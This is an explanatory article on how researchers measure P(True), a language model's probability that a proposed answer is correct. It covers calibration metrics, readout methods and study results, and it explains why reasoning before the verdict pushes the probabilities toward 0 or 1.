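# P(True) self-evaluation in language models, and why reasoning first makes its probabilities extreme

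## What is P(True), and when is it a good probability?

P(True) measures how confident a language model is in a particular statement. A researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability the model gives to "True" as its next word. Answers given a probability of 0.9 should be right about nine times in ten. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues named the measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and researchers still use it. For instance, *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses it while separately varying the language of the question, the answer and the request for a verdict.

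Language models' false answers read as fluently as their true ones, so the text gives a reader little help in deciding whether to act on an answer, check it or discard it. Such a probability would help with that decision if it were trustworthy.

### How a verdict becomes a number

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The input at each step therefore includes everything the model has already written.

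Inside the model the probabilities start out as logits: raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total, so that every token gets a number between 0 and 1 and all the numbers add up to 1:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

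In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to roughly 7.5. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

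The same arithmetic can answer a question. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin suggest ending a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. P(True) does this for truth. Here is a complete prompt in the format of Kadavath and colleagues, with an invented question:

```
Question: Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?
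Proposed Answer: Mercury
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt ends just before the verdict, so the next token is called the verdict token. The model assigns one logit to "A" and another to "B", and since "A" stands for True, the probability of "A" is P(True). Other prompts use "True" and "False" or "Yes" and "No" as the verdict tokens, and the choice of wording and tokens also affects the result.

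When only two tokens are in play, the softmax reduces to a function of the gap between their logits. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes P(True) in this form:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

A gap of 0 between the logits gives a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1.4 gives 0.80, 2.2 gives 0.90, 4.6 gives 0.99 and 6.9 gives 0.999. As the gap grows without limit, the probability approaches 1, so beyond about 0.99 even a large increase in the gap barely changes it.

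Computing P(True) does not require the model to write anything. P(True) distinguishes a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.99, whereas a reader would see the same word, "True", in both cases if the model wrote its most probable verdict.

### Other things that go by the name of confidence

Much of the research relevant to P(True) measures something slightly different, and results for one quantity do not automatically carry over to another.

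Answer-token probability is the probability a model assigns to the answer itself, such as the letter "B" in a multiple-choice test. For a free-text answer, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiply the probabilities of all its tokens and divide by the total for a list of candidate answers. The result depends on the wording as well as the model's belief. One of their questions asks for a description of Addison, who has practised for months for his driving exam. The correct option, "devoted", received a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" received 0.94. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, make the general point that these probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, while users want to know about the claim itself.

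P(True) largely avoids this problem because the answer's wording is already fixed when the model reaches the verdict token. Lettered options also avoid it, but their probabilities must sum to 1, so a model can give 0.9 to the least bad of four wrong options. If the model instead evaluates each option separately with P(True), the four probabilities don't have to sum to 1, and all of them can be low.

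Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". It works with any system that produces text, including commercial ones that hide their token probabilities. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares it with P(True) on the same proposed answers. One prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100, and the other asks for a true-or-false verdict and takes the probability of "A" (true). A model can write "80" for the first prompt and give "A" a probability of 0.99 for the second. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a hybrid method, which stops the model just after it has begun a stated confidence with "0." and averages over the probabilities of the ten possible next digits.

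P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate of whether it knows the answer to a question, made before any answer has been proposed. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce it by sampling 30 answers to each question and fitting an extra output of the network to the share that were correct. In one example, a 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the figure to 78%.

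P(IK) thus estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, whereas P(True) estimates how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example they credit to Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, so a P(IK) of 0.75 is accurate. But if it has picked 51, which is 3 × 17, a good P(True) should be close to 1, and if it has picked 53, which is prime, P(True) should be close to 0.

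### Calibration, worked on ten verdicts

No single verdict of 0.8 can show whether 0.8 was the right number, since the answer simply turns out correct or not. The test needs many verdicts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, a source of confidence is perfectly calibrated if

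P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration differs from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that always gives a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although that probability doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

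The table below shows the verdicts of two imaginary models, X and Y, on the same ten proposed answers, five of which are correct.

| Question and proposed answer | Correct? | P(True), model X | P(True), model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra | yes | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Chemical symbol for tin: Sn | yes | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 17 × 24: 408 | yes | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Longest river in Europe: Danube | no | 0.75 | 0.96 |
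| Author of *Middlemarch*: George Eliot | yes | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Number of moons of Mars: two | yes | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| First person in space: Alan Shepard | no | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Smallest prime above 90: 91 | no | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Largest planet: Saturn | no | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Currency of Japan: won | no | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping verdicts of similar confidence into bins and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. If the top five rows form one bin and the bottom five another, four out of five answers are correct in the top bin and one out of five in the bottom bin. Model X's average confidence is 0.82 in the top bin and 0.22 in the bottom bin, so its points, (0.82, 0.80) and (0.22, 0.20), are almost on the diagonal. Model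 Y's points are (0.97, 0.80) and (0.92, 0.20), and the second is far below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

This comes to ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.02 for X and ½ × 0.17 + ½ × 0.72 = 0.445 for Y.

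ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin. If we sort model X's verdicts into ten bins of width 0.1 instead of two bins, most bins hold a single verdict, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and the ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.27 even though the model is the same. Ten verdicts are far too few for ten bins. The problem shrinks with thousands of verdicts but does not disappear, so we should be wary of comparing ECE values from different papers.

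The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Model X's squared error is only (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for Canberra, but 0.75² = 0.5625 for the Danube. The average over the ten rows is 0.124 for X and 0.428 for Y.

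The Brier score also rewards honest reporting. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. Assigning each a probability of 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while assigning 1.0 gives 0.30. Lower is better, and 0.7 gives the lowest average of any number. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones, so even a perfectly calibrated model can score well above zero.

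AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs, and Model X ranks 23 of them correctly. In the other two, the incorrect Danube answer, at 0.75, ranks above the correct answers about George Eliot and the moons of Mars. The AUROC is therefore 23/25 = 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

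Model Y ranks the claims in the same order as X, so its AUROC is also 0.92. Its ranking is good but its calibration is bad, since it gives a probability of 0.90 to the false claim that Japan uses the won. The opposite case is a model Z that gives 0.5 to everything.

| | ECE (two bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.02 | 0.124 | 0.92 |
| Model Y | 0.445 | 0.428 | 0.92 |
| Model Z (always 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

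Model Z has an ECE of zero because half of the answers happen to be correct, but it doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

Which failing matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed systems, because it does not show whether the probabilities can be taken at face value. That seems too strong if someone only wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a human checker, since Y is as good as X for that. Their view is right for anyone who does take the probabilities at face value. A rule to accept every answer above 0.5 would accept all ten of Y's, five of them wrong. A cut-off of 0.935 would accept six with one error, but nobody could know to choose it without first testing Y on answers whose correctness they already knew.

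### The same method, good and bad

P(True) is a good probability for a given model, prompt and kind of claim if its values match how often those claims are true. The evidence suggests that this varies a lot. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' P(True) values were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included some solved examples, and poorly calibrated when it didn't. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on science questions and found that many gave P(True) values near 1.0 and few intermediate ones, and that the values had no meaningful correlation with correctness.

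Comparisons between P(True) and similar measures are also mixed. Lin and colleagues tested three measures on arithmetic answers from GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. They trained it on addition and subtraction to give a stated confidence and, separately, a version of P(True), and they used the answer-token probability without any such training. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, stated confidence had the best Brier score at 0.220, followed by P(True) at 0.337 and answer-token probability at 0.374. On multiplication and division, where only one answer is correct, the order was reversed, with answer-token probability at 0.104, P(True) at 0.117 and stated confidence at 0.155. This is presumably partly because the answer-token probability is divided among the possible answers when several are correct. Lin and colleagues attributed P(True)'s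 weak results on the multi-answer questions to overfitting in training.

Phalod compared how well P(True) and answer-token probability rank right answers above wrong ones in five small open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.555 with answer-token probability averaged over the length of the answer, and 0.886 with P(True). On TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch common misconceptions, TinyLlama-1.1B's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363 with P(True), meaning that wrong answers tended to get higher P(True) values than right ones. P(True) also had a smaller advantage over answer-token probability without length averaging, and this unaveraged probability was often the better practical choice on TruthfulQA. Larger models may well behave differently, but these results are enough to rule out treating P(True) as calibrated by default.

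### Reasoning before the verdict

In all the prompts above, the model gives its verdict immediately. Users often ask a model to write out its reasoning first. This reasoning is called a rationale, though the literature mostly calls it a chain of thought. For example, a model asked whether 17 × 24 is 408 might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, and only then give its verdict.

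People ask a model to reason before giving a verdict mainly because this improves accuracy on problems with several steps. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token, so the model does not have to reach the verdict in one step. People can also inspect the written reasoning. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write it by default, and developers have built the practice into tools that flag unsafe text or answers that a source document does not support.

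P(True) measures something different when the model writes a rationale before its verdict. If the model gives its verdict immediately, the measured probability is P(True | question, answer). Reasoning first changes this to P(True | question, answer, rationale), so the probability also depends on text the model has just written, which may contain mistakes and usually supports one verdict by the end.

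Reasoning of this kind often raises accuracy. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) found this in *Multiple Choice Questions* when they tested seven models on exam questions from 57 subjects. But the probability a model assigns after reasoning tends to be close to 0 or 1 even when the model is wrong. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Reasoning's Razor* in the probabilities of the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe".

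## How is the probability read from the model?

Researchers read the probability the same way whether or not the model writes a rationale first. They stop the text just before the verdict and take the model's next-token probabilities. Several small decisions in this process change the result, so P(True) can refer to somewhat different numbers in different studies.

### From prompt to number

The researcher first chooses a prompt and uses the same wording for every item. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) show the model a question and its own answer, then ask, "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No."

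The text then has to reach the verdict position, but a model left to itself may open with "The answer is…" or a quotation mark. Chegini and colleagues therefore write the start of the reply themselves. They append `{"classification": "`, the beginning of a record in the JSON data format, so that the only sensible next token is a label. The solved examples of Kadavath and colleagues give the verdict as "(A)" or "(B)". If the model's vocabulary treats the opening bracket as a separate token, the researcher has to supply the bracket too, or the probability will be read one token too early. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, record a model's internal state at the verdict position as well as its probabilities. Their program won't run unless it can reproduce the original prompt exactly, because a shift in position would otherwise cause no visible error.

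At the verdict position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Here is an invented example:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.22 |
| " yes" (with a leading space) | 0.06 |
| "YES" | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.09 |
| " no" (with a leading space) | 0.01 |
| "The" | 0.35 |
| "It" | 0.15 |
| all others | 0.10 |

The first three rows are the same verdict in different spellings, so the researcher adds them up, which gives 0.30 for yes. The two spellings of no give 0.10. The last step is to divide the yes total by the sum of both totals:

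P(True) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the summed probabilities of all variants of each verdict. The result is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Counting only "Yes" and "No" would have given 0.22 / 0.31, or about 0.71.

If each verdict has only one token, the softmax denominator cancels in this division, which leaves the logit-gap formula from the previous section. A gap of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82, and a gap of 5 gives about 0.993. Many programs return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, instead of logits. The formula still works because each token's log-probability is its logit minus the same constant. For example, log-probabilities of −1.20 for "Yes" and −2.30 for "No" have a gap of 1.10, which gives 0.75.

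### What normalising hides, and what it repairs

The figure of 0.75 leaves out the 0.60 that went to "The", "It" and everything else. It is the probability of yes given that the model answers yes or no, and in this example the model would more often have started a sentence, such as "The answer is correct" or "It depends on the year". A careful study would therefore report the total probability of yes and no, 0.40, next to the 0.75. The total matters less when the format leaves little room for other responses. Chegini and colleagues found that the probabilities of their labels typically added up to nearly 1 before normalisation.

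Normalising can also change how answers rank. If a second answer gets 0.60 for yes and 0.38 for no, its raw probability of yes is twice the first answer's, at 0.60 against 0.30. But the first answer ranks higher after normalising, at 0.75 against 0.61.

Xie and colleagues compared raw and normalised scores for five open models on seven tasks, three of which used the yes-or-no question about a finished answer. When Gemma-3-4B judged its own answers to trivia questions with retrieved documents available, normalising raised AUROC from 0.516, barely better than chance, to 0.819. For GLM-4-9B on the same task, AUROC fell from 0.771 to 0.768. Normalised confidence did slightly worse in five of the 35 comparisons, although Xie and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms raw confidence. The gains probably depend on how much probability a model puts on other words and how much that share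 varies from item to item. Normalising is still the sensible default, since the losses were at most 0.018 and the largest gain was 0.331.

The choice of token variants seems to matter less, at least for ranking. Gulati and Wunder tried a naive rule that counted every token beginning with "no", in any capitalisation, as a no. The rule matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 model, including " not" and " November". Across three open models and two sets of mathematics problems, its AUROC never differed from that of exact matching by more than about 0.001. The stray tokens presumably had almost no probability at that position. Exact matching is still safer, because a prompt that invites longer replies could give " not" much more probability.

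### Choices that move the number

A model can give its verdict as a letter ("A" or "B") or a word ("True" or "False"), and it can favour one token regardless of the claim. Lettered options at least give every answer a label of similar length. Kadavath and colleagues found that multiple-choice probabilities were better calibrated when the model only had to write a letter than when it had to write out the whole answer. That result concerns answer-token probability, so it does not settle whether letters make better verdict tokens than "True" and "False".

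When the options are labelled with letters, their order also matters. Suppose a model's evaluation of a claim produces a logit gap of 1.5 in favour of True, but the model also adds 1.0 to the logit of "A" whatever "A" stands for. P(True) is then 0.92 if True is option A (a gap of 2.5) and 0.62 if True is option B (a gap of 0.5). Asking in both orders and averaging the gaps recovers the original 1.5, which gives a P(True) of 0.82, provided that the preference for "A" is constant. Averaging does not correct a preference for the word "True" itself. A researcher could detect that preference by also asking whether the answer is *false* and checking whether the two probabilities add up to about 1.

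Kadavath and colleagues measured a case of label bias, again for answer-token probability. They replaced the last option in multiple-choice exam questions with "none of the above". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave this option too little probability, which hurt both accuracy and calibration. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. A low probability on a label can thus reflect a general bias against the label as well as evidence against the answer.

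Solved examples in the prompt show the model the expected format, which moves probability from words like "The" to the verdict tokens. They also suggest how often answers are right, and they affect calibration, which the next section covers. Kadavath and colleagues use a fixed prompt with six examples, three true and three false, and they say it was the first prompt they tried. In one version, the model is also given five answers it sampled for the same question and then evaluates one of them, so the probability also depends on the others.

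The software divides all the logits by the sampling temperature, T, before it draws a token. A gap of 1.5 between the True and False logits gives a probability of 0.82 for True at T = 1, but 0.95 at T = 0.5 and 0.68 at T = 2. Researchers therefore need to know whether their software reports probabilities from before or after this division. Later remedies deliberately use the same division, which is then called temperature scaling.

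If the model writes a rationale first, temperature also influences which rationale it writes, and a different rationale can change the readout. Even greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, does not fix the text completely. Gulati and Wunder found that only about 47% of their greedy outputs were identical from one run to the next.

### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its logits, but users of a commercial model get only what the provider's interface returns. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* gives a limit of 20 tokens per position, each with its log-probability, and states that fewer may be returned.

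A limit of 20 is usually enough, since the verdict tokens tend to be near the top of the list. Xie and colleagues count a missing verdict token as zero, so P(True) is exactly 1 when only "No" is missing. If both verdicts are missing, the formula divides zero by zero, and Gulati and Wunder assign 0.5. To test the effect of the limit, they recomputed their scores using only the top 20 tokens. AUROC changed by at most about 0.0001, and the 0.5 rule applied to at most seven of 4,883 answers in any of their six experiments.

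Reasoning models are a bigger obstacle. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to the model family it launched in 2026, tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so their users cannot read P(True) this way, either before or after reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so their users could still ask for a rationale in the ordinary reply and read the probability of the verdict token at the end, although this rationale may differ from the reasoning the model writes when its reasoning mode is on.

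Even when a model officially supports log-probabilities, the API may not return the ones needed. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another developer later got all 20 from GPT-5.4. The written token's probability alone only narrows P(True) to a range. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.90, "No" can have anything from 0 to 0.10, so P(True) lies between 0.90 and 1. In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted to use the probabilities of class labels as a confidence signal got an empty list whenever the reply was forced into a fixed JSON structure, an obvious way to control where the label appears.

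Without log-probabilities, a user can estimate the probability by asking for the verdict many times and counting the yeses. In 100 draws, a probability of 0.82 will produce about 82 yeses, give or take four. The method fails near 0 and 1. If the probability is 0.993, about half of all sets of 100 draws will be all yeses, and at 0.999 about nine in ten will, so the user can hardly tell the two apart. A single written verdict is much worse. When Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers to school mathematics problems, Gulati and Wunder obtained an AUROC of 0.582 from the written verdict and 0.873 from the underlying probability.

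When the model reasons first, counting sampled answers also measures a different quantity from a readout of the probability of "Yes". Each sampled answer follows a new rationale, so the count averages over many rationales, while a readout depends on just one. For example, a model could give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 after seven of ten rationales and 0.01 after the other three. Counting would then give about 0.70, far from any of the ten readouts.

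### Where the rationale goes

Studies of reasoning and confidence put the rationale in different places. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24. It correctly writes that 17 × 20 is 340, but then writes that 17 × 4 is 58 instead of 68, so it answers 398 instead of 408. The table shows what a researcher could measure.

| Place of the rationale | Text before the token that is read | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
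| Before an answer | question, rationale | probability of the answer "398" |
| Between a proposed answer and the verdict | question, "398", rationale that checks it | P(True) after a check |
| In a finished solution, visible | question, rationale that led to "398", "398" | P(True) given the working |
| In a finished solution, hidden | question, "398" | P(True) without a rationale |
| After the verdict | question, "398" | P(True) without a rationale |

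In the first arrangement, the model reasons its way to an answer, and the researcher reads the probability of the answer's own token. Once the text contains "340 + 58 =", the model should give 398 a very high probability, because that is the correct sum. This probability shows how well the answer follows from the working, but may contain little information about whether the working is sound. Chegini and colleagues use this arrangement for safety classification, where the answer is "Safe" or "Unsafe", and Fu and colleagues use it in their multiple-choice experiments.

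In the second, someone has already proposed 398, and the model reasons about whether to accept it. The rationale can now contradict the answer, since a model that multiplies correctly will get 408 and give "True" a probability near 0. In the hallucination tests of Chegini and colleagues, for example, the model receives a question, a source document and an answer, reasons, and then labels the answer "PASS" if the document supports it or "FAIL" if it does not.

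Chegini and colleagues append the same text to read the probability with or without reasoning. To read it without reasoning, they append the text directly after the prompt. For reasoning models, they also insert an empty reasoning section, so that the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. To read the probability after reasoning, they let the model finish and then append the text. They can also cut the reasoning off after any token and read the probability there, which lets them follow it as the reasoning proceeds. A model trained to always reason has rarely been given an empty reasoning section, so its probability without reasoning may partly reflect an unfamiliar prompt.

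A model can also judge a finished solution in response to a separate question. Gulati and Wunder let a model solve a mathematics problem, then show it the problem, the working and the answer and ask for a yes-or-no verdict. Kadavath and colleagues likewise evaluated full written solutions to mathematics problems. The verdict then follows a rationale, but the model wrote that rationale to reach the answer, so all of it supports 398. The model might still notice that 17 × 4 is not 58, but it can't write that down first and has to detect the error in the single step that produces the verdict. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that models have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from someone else's, so the judging model may not treat the working as its own.

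If the researcher removes the working and shows only 398, the measurement is again P(True) without a rationale. The reasoning that produced 398 may have made it more likely to be correct, but that reasoning is no longer in the model's input when it computes the verdict. With commercial reasoning models, it is hard to verify that the reasoning has been removed. A provider can hide it from the user and still keep it available to the model, and OpenAI offers an option to preserve reasoning from one request to the next.

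A rationale written after the verdict cannot affect the verdict's probability, because the model computes each token's probability only from the text before it. An application can therefore read the verdict first and then let the model explain it to the user. The instruction to explain could still shift the probability, because it is in the prompt, which comes before the verdict.

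## How well calibrated is P(True) without a rationale?

Calibration depends on when the model was made and how it was trained. In 2022, the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested gave P(True) values that roughly matched how often its answers were right, provided the prompt contained solved examples from the same task. Models from 2025 and 2026 are often good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but many give values close to 0 or 1 before writing any reasoning about the verdict.

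### The 2022 test on other people's answers

In a 2022 study, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested four language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). These models were trained only to predict text, whereas most models people use today are also trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

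For the first test of P(True), the researchers turned each multiple-choice question in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, into two true-or-false items, one proposing the correct answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong option. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near the ends. Answers it gave a P(True) near 1 were correct less often than predicted, and those it gave a P(True) near 0 were correct more often. Calibration improved with model size.

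This was a fairly easy test. A randomly picked wrong option can be simple to reject, and because exactly half the claims were true, a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would also have been perfectly calibrated.

### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

The researchers then had the models judge their own answers. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage), arithmetic problems, GSM8K (school math word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

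A model has trouble catching its own mistakes because it already assigned them enough probability to write them. If it has wrongly learned that James Monroe was the third US president, that error will lead it to give the answer and then to favour "True" when it judges the answer. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such answers lie near the model's boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about what it writes.

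They also had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers. These results support the idea that a capable model's answers are hard to judge, but they don't isolate the effect of a model judging its own answers, since small models presumably also make cruder mistakes.

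The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were still right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The calibration figures for the small models are less meaningful, because those models got almost every arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval problem wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

The GSM8K answers included the full working, so the trivia, Lambada and arithmetic results are cleaner examples of P(True) without a rationale.

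### What the examples in the prompt changed

Without solved examples from the task itself, P(True) was typically close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition "zero-shot", although the prompt still contained their six fixed examples. The largest model's P(True) values clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated. For instance, almost all of its arithmetic answers got values above 0.5.

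Model Y in the earlier example also combined good ranking with bad calibration, but its values were all close to 1, while typical values here were too cautious. The difficulty of judging one's own answers may explain part of this caution, and the prompt probably explains some of it too. A model trained to predict text predicts which verdict would come next in this particular document, and six examples from assorted tasks, half of them true, provide little information about how often answers to *these* questions are right.

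In the "20-shot" condition, the prompt contained 20 solved examples drawn at random from the same test. These improved calibration much more than AUROC. We would expect this if the model learned from the examples how common right answers were and how extreme its probabilities should be, since shifting or stretching all the logit gaps changes the probabilities without changing their order. Some of the good calibration therefore came from the labelled examples, and someone with a new kind of question and no answer key could not have reproduced it.

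The researchers also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. In their example, the question asks for the third US president, the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge Monroe. The list shows the model alternative answers and which one came up most. Adding the samples improved performance significantly on short-answer tasks, and less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Combining the five samples with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier score on every task.

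More examples did not help in every respect. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the fixed prompt seemed to do better than the 20 examples at picking out a set of mostly correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues suggest the length of the answers may be the reason.

### Confidence before there is an answer

The same researchers tested P(IK), the trained estimate of whether the model knows the answer to a question, and found that it too could rank questions well while being poorly calibrated. When they trained the largest model's estimate on trivia questions alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194 against 0.151). On Lambada, the estimates were consistently far too low, and the Brier score was 0.431, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Adding Lambada, arithmetic and programming questions to the training reduced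 the Brier score on Lambada to 0.108.

One of these experiments also shows that reasoning text can change a confidence estimate. The researchers placed hints before GSM8K problems, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions that the model had written itself produced lower values than correct ones, but they still partly misled the model.

### Dividing the logits by 2.5

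In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues looked at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people prefer. These models seemed very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

For a verdict with two possible tokens, this division would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and a probability of 0.999 into 0.94. It would not change the order of any two answers. A single number worked for all three evaluations, which suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left the information in them intact.

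This experiment's result may not apply to P(True), because Kadavath and colleagues report it with their multiple-choice and true-or-false results, before they turn to models judging their own answers. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this adjustment could not repair.

### Current models on trivia and mathematics

The March 2026 results of Xie and colleagues cover more recent open models. The table gives the normalised P(True) results for two of their yes-or-no tasks, trivia questions and GSM8K, with no solved examples in the prompt.

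| Model | Trivia: correct | Trivia: AUROC | Trivia: ECE | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: AUROC | GSM8K: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 0.829 | 0.255 | 92% | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73% | 0.859 | 0.181 | 96% | 0.787 | 0.026 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.775 | 0.411 | 86% | 0.686 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 0.814 | 0.231 | 93% | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| GLM-4 9B | 61% | 0.748 | 0.315 | 65% | 0.734 | 0.137 |

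On trivia, the models ranked their answers fairly well but were poorly calibrated. Giving them retrieved documents reduced the ECE to between 0.124 and 0.244, partly because they then answered more questions correctly.

The low ECE values on GSM8K are less impressive than they look, because a model with high accuracy can get a low ECE without ever expressing doubt. Qwen3 30B got 96.4% of the problems right, so giving every answer a probability of 1 would have produced an ECE of only 0.036, compared with the 0.026 it achieved.

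Xie and colleagues also sorted Qwen3 4B's trivia answers by P(True) and divided them into ten equal groups:

| Group of answers | Average P(True) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.000 | 16.5% |
| 2nd | 0.001 | 20.9% |
| 3rd | 0.234 | 23.9% |
| 4th | 0.977 | 34.3% |
| 5th | 1.000 | 45.4% |
| 6th | 1.000 | 59.5% |
| 7th | 1.000 | 73.8% |
| 8th | 1.000 | 82.2% |
| 9th | 1.000 | 91.2% |
| Highest tenth | 1.000 | 94.3% |

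The model's P(True) was already close to saturation here, although it had written no reasoning before the verdict. In another experiment from the same paper, the model looked up documents whenever its P(True) fell below a chosen threshold. It did so for 25.0% of questions with a threshold of 0.1 and for 30.6% with a threshold of 0.9, so only about 6% of the values were between 0.1 and 0.9.

The extreme values in the table still contained useful information. The fifth and highest groups both had an average P(True) that rounds to 1.000, but 45% of the answers were right in the fifth and 94% in the highest. Rounding hides the difference between their P(True) values. For example, a logit gap of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997 and a gap of 16 gives 0.9999999. Xie and colleagues attribute the sharpening to reinforcement learning.

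### Has an extreme score lost its information?

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* is more pessimistic, concluding from 685,000 answers by 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models that a model whose scores cluster at the extremes can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

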